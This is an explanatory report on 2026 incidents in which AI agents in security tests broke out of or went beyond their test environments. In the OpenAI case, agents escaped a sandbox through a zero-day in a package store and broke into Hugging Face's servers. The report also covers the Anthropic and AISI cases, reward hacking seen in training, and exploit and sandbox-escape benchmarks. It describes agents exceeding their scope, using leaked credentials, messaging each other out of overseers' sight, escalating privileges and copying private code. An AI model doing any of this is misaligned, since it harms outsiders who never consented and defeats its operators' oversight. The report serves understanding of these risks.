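# AI agents that break through security boundaries to finish a task: capability, motives and harm to bystanders

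## What does it mean for an AI agent to pursue a goal through a security boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs. Because they can run commands on a computer, the people who deploy them restrict them with controls such as an isolated machine, a rule that blocks network traffic or a password. Any control that limits what an agent can reach or do is a security boundary. An agent pursues a goal through such a boundary when it gets past the control, or acts beyond what its operator authorised, in order to finish its task.

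In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted against real systems belonging to people outside the tests. The organisations were the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The cases differ in kind, and explaining how requires some terms.

### How a goal reaches an agent

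A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. A harness can be very simple. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave their agents only a command line and a way to submit an answer.

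An agent first gets its goal from the prompt, the written instructions for the task. The prompt may also set out the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the operator has authorised, though often only in part. In a notice about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) recounted that AISI's prompt named the simulated networks its agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The prompt contained no explicit instructions on how the agents were allowed to use the open internet, which they could also reach.

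An automated program called a scorer then decides whether the agent has passed. Scorers commonly check only the result, not how the agent reached it. In the test that Marchand and colleagues built, a run succeeds if the agent submits a string of characters that exactly matches a hidden one. They credit this strict rule with preventing reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. That seems to overstate what the rule does, because an exact match proves that the agent has the string but not how it got it. During development, they found four unintended ways that models got out without using the planted weakness, and they look for new ones by analysing the records of successful runs.

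Success during training also shapes how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the model earns a high score by going out of bounds, training makes it more likely to do so again. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed its training records for a technical report on its own incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup that gave it access to the original, copied the library and received a reward. An agent therefore starts a new task influenced by both the prompt and a trained tendency to do what earns a high score.

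Some tasks can't be solved in the intended way, usually because their designers made a mistake, so an agent that stays within bounds can only fail them. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

### What a sandbox is made of

A sandbox is a computing environment that keeps whatever runs inside it away from other systems. Its innermost layer is often a container, a group of programs with its own files and view of the machine. A container still shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on. A virtual machine isolates more strongly because it imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. Network rules separately limit which addresses the sandbox can reach. Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine, so that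 an agent that escaped the container would still be confined.

The operator of a sandboxed agent gives it a command line because it needs one to do its work. The agent therefore doesn't have to break in first, and the only open question is whether it can get out of the sandbox.

Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent that writes software must install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers publish in public registries. OpenAI supplied these through an internal package store, a product called Artifactory, so that containers did not have to contact the public registries themselves. This reduces exposure, but agents must be able to reach the store from inside the sandbox, and the store must be able to fetch packages from outside, so a flaw in the store can give agents a way out. OpenAI had also issued the same login for the store to many separate runs, which let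 supposedly isolated agents leave files there for one another.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, concludes in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that blocking outbound internet traffic can still leave a way out. Its example is from earlier in 2026, when the security company Check Point showed that the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code blocked web traffic but allowed domain name lookups, which could carry data out. OpenAI deployed a fix in February.

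Intruders of any sort rely on a fairly small set of methods. They use credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access, and sometimes find these in public files. They also exploit software flaws. The most prized is the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intruder who gets in with an ordinary user's rights will try to gain an administrator's, which is called privilege escalation. The intruder can then move to the next machine, often with credentials from the last one, which is called lateral movement. The SANS writer thought the methods in OpenAI's case mundane by professional standards. The new element was an agent that combined them from start to finish without supervision.

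### Why testers switch safeguards off

The 2026 cases began in security exercises, most of them capture-the-flag tasks. In such a task, the agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, by any method it can find. Testers include realistic details because they want to know how a model would perform against real targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not in itself clear evidence that the agent has left the simulation.

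Publicly released models usually run behind cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous security work. In capability tests the filters are often off, because a test with them on would mostly measure the filters. Developers want to know what the underlying model can do so that they can choose their safeguards. AISI wants to know what a capable attacker could do with the model, and it gave its agents open internet access for the same reason.

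"Safeguards off" can mean different things, though. Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but left the model's own safety training in place. In its first public notice of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) described models with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning that the models themselves were less likely to refuse security work. None of these set-ups is the product customers use, so the incidents are weak evidence about how that product behaves.

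A capture-the-flag task instructs the agent to attack something, so a break-in during the task does not by itself violate the agent's instructions. The boundary that matters is scope, meaning whose computers the agent may break into, even where no technical barrier enforces it. Anthropic accepted that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment works. Its prompts set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

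### Three situations that news reports merge

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the package store to escape a sandbox that had no direct internet access. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models reached the internet through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, both believed the test environment was offline, and Anthropic told the models that it was. The models did not have to defeat any safeguards to get online, but they then broke into the systems of real organisations.

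At AISI, agents misused internet access that the institute had given them so they could download tools. One agent used it to try to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* states that no model escaped its sandbox.

News coverage left out much of this. The summary of *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) described the Claude models as breaking "free of sandbox", although there was no barrier to break. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) also described AISI's case as an escape. The word fits only if it covers any way of leaving the exercise, and then it no longer tells the reader whether a barrier failed or was never built.

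The distinction concerns the tester's own boundary. Beyond that boundary the cases look more alike, because in all of them agents ended up working against the defences of outsiders who had not consented. A single incident can also involve more than one of the three situations. Before OpenAI's agents broke out, agents in its research environment had been exchanging messages through the package store, using the login OpenAI had issued them. This was misuse of the access they had been given and did not require exploiting a security flaw.

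We separate these situations because they support different conclusions. When an agent breaks through a barrier, that is evidence of what agents can do. When it takes a path that was left open, that is evidence about how carefully people built the test, not about whether the agent could have forced its way out. When the operator granted the access, there is only the agent's conduct and the clarity of its instructions left to judge.

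But an operator's mistake does not excuse the agent. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what people intend. By September, after a longer investigation, it had changed its mind and concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

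### Whose goal, and how likely

None of the three organisations reported finding that the agents had a motive of their own, such as survival. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned one. The organisations were judging their own models or their own tests, and they relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which Anthropic calls a useful but imperfect guide. Still, their conclusions agree with each other and fit the agents' actions.

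Following the letter of their assignment does not make the agents aligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. OpenAI intended to measure skill at exploiting software flaws, but its agents went looking for the answers, and a stolen answer does not measure that skill.

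A goal can also be unsafe even if a person assigned it. Uuk and colleagues draw on an older theoretical argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference because these help with almost any objective. Agents that collect passwords and internet access to pass a test fit the claim about gathering resources quite well. The claims about self-preservation and resisting interference are stronger and need their own evidence.

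Where an agent's goal came from affects which remedy will work. Anthropic thought its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A clearer prompt may restrain an agent that is going too far to complete its assignment, but it would do little about an agent with a hidden purpose.

An agent's ability, what it can do when it tries, is also different from its propensity, how readily it does so without being asked. Marchand and colleagues told their agents that escape was the objective, so their results concern only ability, and they note that risk also depends on intent. A test of propensity must give the agent an opportunity to cross a boundary without telling it to. Anthropic built such a test after its incidents, a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, the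 model in Anthropic's most worrying case, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

Propensity can change a great deal while the model stays the same. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of security test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's ordinary harness with its standard instructions. Propensity can also fall from one model to the next while capability rises, so a model that seldom crosses a security boundary may do more damage when it does. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date,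 but also more capable than its predecessors of working around restrictions.

Evidence about both capability and propensity was thin before the summer of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found too little evidence to tell whether present capabilities and propensities would develop into a loss of human control. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for such a loss "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to hold outside the laboratory. The 2026 incidents reached real systems, but they are few and happened with safeguards off. Capability is much easier to measure than propensity, since a tester can order an agent to break out and count how often it succeeds.

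## How well do models break out of or into systems when told to try?

Most public evidence about models' ability to break out of or into systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different models attempt under the same rules. The most useful one here is ExploitGym, which appeared in May 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

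### ExploitGym

To use a flaw in a program, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, a working way to make the program do what the attacker wants. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. Academics at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed the benchmark. Their co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

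The 898 tasks use real flaws that the software's makers have since fixed. Ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects account for 520 of them, V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, for 185, and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for 193. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The input usually does little more than crash the program, and the agent has to build on it until it can run its own code with rights it should not have. As in any capture-the-flag task, it proves this by submitting a hidden string.

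To pass, an agent must get the string by exploiting the flaw that the task supplied. A second agent judges this from the record of the run. On 58 runs that human experts also judged, the judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and was too lenient on the other two. Only the Opus judge scored Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's result may be slightly too high.

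In the main experiment, agents had two hours per task. The researchers turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and the target software's standard defences, such as randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Obtained the string | Passed | Still passed with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
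| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best model passed about 17% of the tasks, but it obtained the string in another 69 tasks by exploiting a different flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful weakness close to the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw wouldn't work and looked for another way in. The researchers don't count these runs as passes because they want to compare models on the same flaws, though a real intruder would consider them successes.

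The standard defences stopped most of the attacks, but not all. Mythos Preview still passed 45 of its 157 tasks with the defences on. In one V8 task with the defences off, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program, and eventually ran its own code. It failed when the defences were turned back on.

Low scores don't always mean low ability. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor partly because it often gave up early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. With OpenAI's default filters turned back on, as in the released product, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

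Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. The researchers did not have a known solution for every flaw, and they told the research group Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as the highest possible score. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. An agent working through ExploitGym would also run into many tasks that it cannot solve as intended, which affects how it behaves.

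Scores have risen quickly since May. OpenAI released Astra in September, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 42.4%, or about two-thirds of the solvable tasks if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Claude Mythos 5 28.4% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from May, because the agents had more time. OpenAI also lifted a six-hour limit for its own two models, although it says this made little difference.

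A new version of an existing model can also improve results. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security specialists. It scored 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That is close to Astra's result and about three times the ordinary GPT-5.5's score in the original two-hour test.

### CyberGym and ExploitBench

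Some of the same researchers had published an easier benchmark, *CyberGym*, in 2025. It has 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in open-source projects. The agent reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. It doesn't have to gain control of anything. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 51%, and Mythos Preview scored 83% the following April. By June, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its faulty tasks allow. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw.

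ExploitBench covers only V8, but in more detail. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it. It tests agents on 41 flaws that are known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run code, with the standard defences left on. Agents earn credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to full control, and *ExploitBench* (2026) explains that they keep the credit even if later attempts fail to reproduce the capability.

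Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% and Astra 100%. Astra's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the agent receives the known flaw, its patch and debugging tools, and that the score combines five attempts at each flaw. Models may also have read about these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

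OpenAI shared that worry and built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with more turns. The new version is also harder because it counts only full control as success, includes official releases of Chrome, and contains some flaws that may not be exploitable. Even so, 39% is probably a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do against a flaw it has not seen before. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

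### Crossing a network

An exploit gets an intruder into one program or machine. To test whether agents can go further, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines and a planned attack route. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

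Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower. In AISI's later test, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

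These ranges are small networks, and the agent starts with access to them. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. The results therefore show that models can sustain a long attack, but not that they could do so while a security team was trying to stop them. Many real networks are also small and poorly monitored, and the ranges may resemble those fairly closely.

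Irregular, the contractor that ran Anthropic's tests, has a similar benchmark of complete attacks, CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI collected scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra.

### Getting out of a sandbox

The benchmark closest in subject to the 2026 incidents is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues at Oxford and AISI published in March 2026. It has 18 tasks, each with a planted weakness. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the container software or its settings, and six in the kernel. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would probably need to complete it.

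At first, each model had five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments models read and write. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They rarely had trouble when the weakness was a careless setting, a mistake people make when they set up a test environment in a hurry. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level and never at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

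The researchers had to update the paper within about two months because Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Its budget of 100 million tokens per attempt was 40 times larger than before, so the model does not account for the whole improvement. But with the same budget, GPT-5.5 failed 32 attempts, while Mythos Preview failed 14. In all 14, Mythos Preview's exploit crashed the sandbox. In a real system, a crash like that would probably alert someone, but it could also take down a machine that other people were using.

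All 18 weaknesses belong to documented types, and nobody monitors the agent while it works. The benchmark shows that a strong model can escape a badly configured or unpatched container, but it doesn't measure how often one could escape a well-built sandbox.

Anthropic described a different kind of test in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had another model play an investigator and explicitly ask Mythos Preview to find a way out of its sandbox, which Mythos Preview did. That escape is evidence only of ability, because the model was following instructions. Mythos Preview then took further steps that nobody had asked for, which are evidence of propensity.

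One test is limited evidence, but Anthropic had also seen the model use the same technique without being asked. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to reach the internet and download data that gave it a shortcut through its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, which would be a few dozen successes in the several hundred thousand records Anthropic sampled. In every observed case, the model used the access only to complete its task. We can't infer from the training figures how often the model would do this elsewhere.

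### How budgets and targets change the result

The amount of computing a tester allows can change the result as much as the choice of model. Marchand and colleagues found that success rates rose steadily each time they multiplied the token budget, at least until crashes interfered. Wang and colleagues extended the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six for two of the models. Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its solutions in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Mythos Preview's official score therefore understates what it could do with more time.

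AISI has run into the same difficulty. It estimates the length of security task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and caps the tokens the model may use. Without the cap, success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agent that runs for days on a developer's own computers may have a much larger token budget than the one behind a published score.

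Real systems can be harder to break into than these tests suggest. In most of the tests, somebody has told the agent about a flaw or planted one for it to find. An agent attacking a real system has to find its own way in, and there may not be one. Epoch AI therefore separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It thinks Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation but is less sure about discovery. Companies reported many more serious flaws after the model's release, but they were also spending far more money looking for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

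In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, agents attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels and exploited several zero-days. But Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the highest level, called Elite.

OpenAI's own assessment sounds more alarming. OpenAI reports that, in tests led by security experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Opening a file was enough for the browser attack to escape the sandbox and reach the computer. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The two assessments are compatible because OpenAI described what Astra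 achieved at its best, while Irregular measured how it did across a fixed set of challenges. Astra can break into some well-defended systems but can't yet reliably break into any particular one.

### The trend from late 2025 to autumn 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

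In the spring it was unclear whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. Later results suggest continued but uneven growth. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in June. Astra's gains in September were much larger, including on CyScenarioBench and on the recent V8 flaws, where memorised answers are less likely to have helped. That same month, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, as its strongest models yet for cyber work.

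Developers may not be able to avoid this growth by leaving security out of a model's training. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, but it still passed 22% of ExploitGym, more than Mythos Preview did with two hours per task. Anthropic thinks Opus 5's skill in cyber tasks probably comes from general improvement.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was better at finding flaws and less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. The sandbox result reflects the model's inclination to escape, not its ability to do so.

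## How did OpenAI's agents get from a test to Hugging Face's servers?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, 2026, while working on ExploitGym. The events that led to the break-in began about two months earlier, when agents on ordinary training tasks started probing the package store that supplied their sandboxes with software.

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, have published accounts of the case. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and a longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation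 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI gave the METR team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. That was far too much to read, so the team left most of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, so there is little evidence about May and June beyond OpenAI's own statements.

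### Notes in the package store

On May 7, OpenAI began training an experimental model by reinforcement learning, according to a talk it gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. The programmer Willison (2026) summarised the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files and tried to make the package store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. OpenAI later found that an agent had already written a file there on April 20.

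On May 12, an agent with a similar task was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents probing the store found such notes and added their own, which started the message board.

An event on May 13 looks a lot like a small version of what happened in July. An agent from the same training experiment needed the same protein file. The experiment had internet access through a controlled web service, but the agent's public searches didn't find the file. The agent then guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and used a Hugging Face user's access token, already exposed on the internet, to look for the file there.

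By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but it shows that agents also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials outside ExploitGym and without being given a security task.

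Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't mention any action in response.

On June 11, according to Willison, OpenAI began training another experimental model, this one "highly persistent". Its agents could use the package store and read what earlier agents had left there. The description fits the internal research model that later drove the intrusion. OpenAI confirms that it trained that model while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

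Some evidence from June comes from outside OpenAI. In September, eight researchers published an analysis, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Three of them work at the startup Parse and had learned that internal OpenAI agents tried to use its product in June.

### Administrator access and the alert of June 27

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in the package store that let them turn their ordinary shared login into an administrator's. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. Three days later they were running their own code inside the store.

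OpenAI had a good chance to stop this on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack computers, so a network scan may have looked like normal test behavior. But the responders had also identified the test, the message board and the route into the network, three of the main elements of what happened two weeks later.

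The agents carried on for another week. Late on July 4, their activity overloaded the store and took it down. This set off another alert on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorised account and code that could run commands, which showed that someone or something had taken over the store. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Early on July 6, OpenAI brought a new copy of the store online. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

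The repair removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions that contained the flaw and limited the requests agents could make. The replacement also wiped the messages that agents had left. These were reasonable steps against a software flaw, but they did little about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at the time or see the significance of the messages, although its responders had described the board eight days before the store was taken down for repair.

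Security tests resumed on July 7 with the same research model, and many of the ExploitGym tasks were still impossible. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

### Back on the internet

After the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt store, which had kept agents off the internet for less than two days.

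With this first access, the agents could load web pages but could not fill in forms or send data, according to Swarm traces. They got around the limit by combining ordinary public web tools, mainly a link shortener, where they created almost a million links. The researchers followed the links and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that this material matched what it had found in its own investigation. The links are valuable evidence because they were on the public internet and OpenAI had no part in selecting them.

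Also on July 8, agents found a new way to leave one another messages in the store, by putting the text in folder names. By the end of the day they were asking one another for public Hugging Face material related to OpenAI's tests.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out by exploiting flaws in the package store instead. OpenAI's first public notice, on July 21, said that the agents moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. The technical report is later and much more detailed, so its version, given here, is probably more accurate.

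The agents also took over their first system outside OpenAI on July 9. Someone had put a poorly protected CyberGym application on the internet using Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The agents exploited the application and gained administrator rights inside that customer's container. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The container was much more useful to the agents than the package store because they could run programs in it and send whatever requests they liked. They used it as the base for their attack on Hugging Face.

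That evening, agents found a leaked login in a public archive. The login belonged to a user of another online service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents used the account to store tools, stolen credentials and data.

### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's clusters

On the morning of July 10, an agent running on the research model found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on the site. It checked that the accounts could upload material and posted the tokens on the message board. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working tokens at this point, but even one would have been enough for the next step.

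Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded. Hugging Face rejected others as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server.

Early on July 11, an agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users. When somebody uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it to prepare a preview. The agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this process, and at 04:38 UTC the server returned some of its internal files, including the credentials. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board.

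The agents could now read files on the server but not run anything there. At 16:07, an agent used a second flaw in the same process to run a command on a worker, one of the many copies of the program that handles datasets. Another agent then built a tool for controlling workers remotely. By the end, agents had run code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face's workers run in clusters, which are groups of machines managed by one system. On the evening of July 11, an agent on one worker gained full control of the machine that worker ran on. Shortly before midnight, agents found a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which revealed about 54 possible destinations. Early on July 12, they started their own programs in two other clusters, and at least one of those programs had access to the machine it ran on.

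All of this took less than 13 hours from the first command on a worker. OpenAI says the agents gained administrative and machine-level access across several clusters, but their rights varied by cluster. In one, they had access equivalent to an administrator's and used it to list what was there. In another, they could create a program with special privileges. The compromise was serious, but it did not give the agents unlimited control over everything Hugging Face runs.

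Thirteen hours also sounds more efficient than the attack was. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, and most of them failed and led nowhere, as Fortune (2026) reported from the July 27 timeline. The daily totals appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Taking over and setting up the outside base |
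| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of the actions came before July 11, when the agents first got anything out of Hugging Face's production servers. The agents moved quickly because they could make thousands of attempts and needed only a few to work.

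Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI describes no intervention that night.

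The remaining agents kept going for another day and a half. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They used a stolen credential to connect their outside base to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the protection around its source code. On July 13, they copied four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to one repository, which triggered an automatic process that ran their code, but nobody merged the change into Hugging Face's software.

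Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and got Modal to close off the base. The last action in Hugging Face's records is from 14:14 UTC. Most of the agents had already disappeared on July 12, which may have limited the attack as much as the lock-out did.

### The models involved

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wijk and colleagues, who could not rule out a small contribution from other models. These are shares of the number of agents, not of activity or damage. The investigators also received transcripts from 1,196 agents that had used the main message board, of which 1,074 ran on the research model and 122 (about 10%) on Sol. Sol agents therefore seem to have been somewhat less likely to move from the message board to the attack, although the figures are rough.

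The research model is about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it. On July 21, the company called it an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) repeats that this model was the main driver of the incident.

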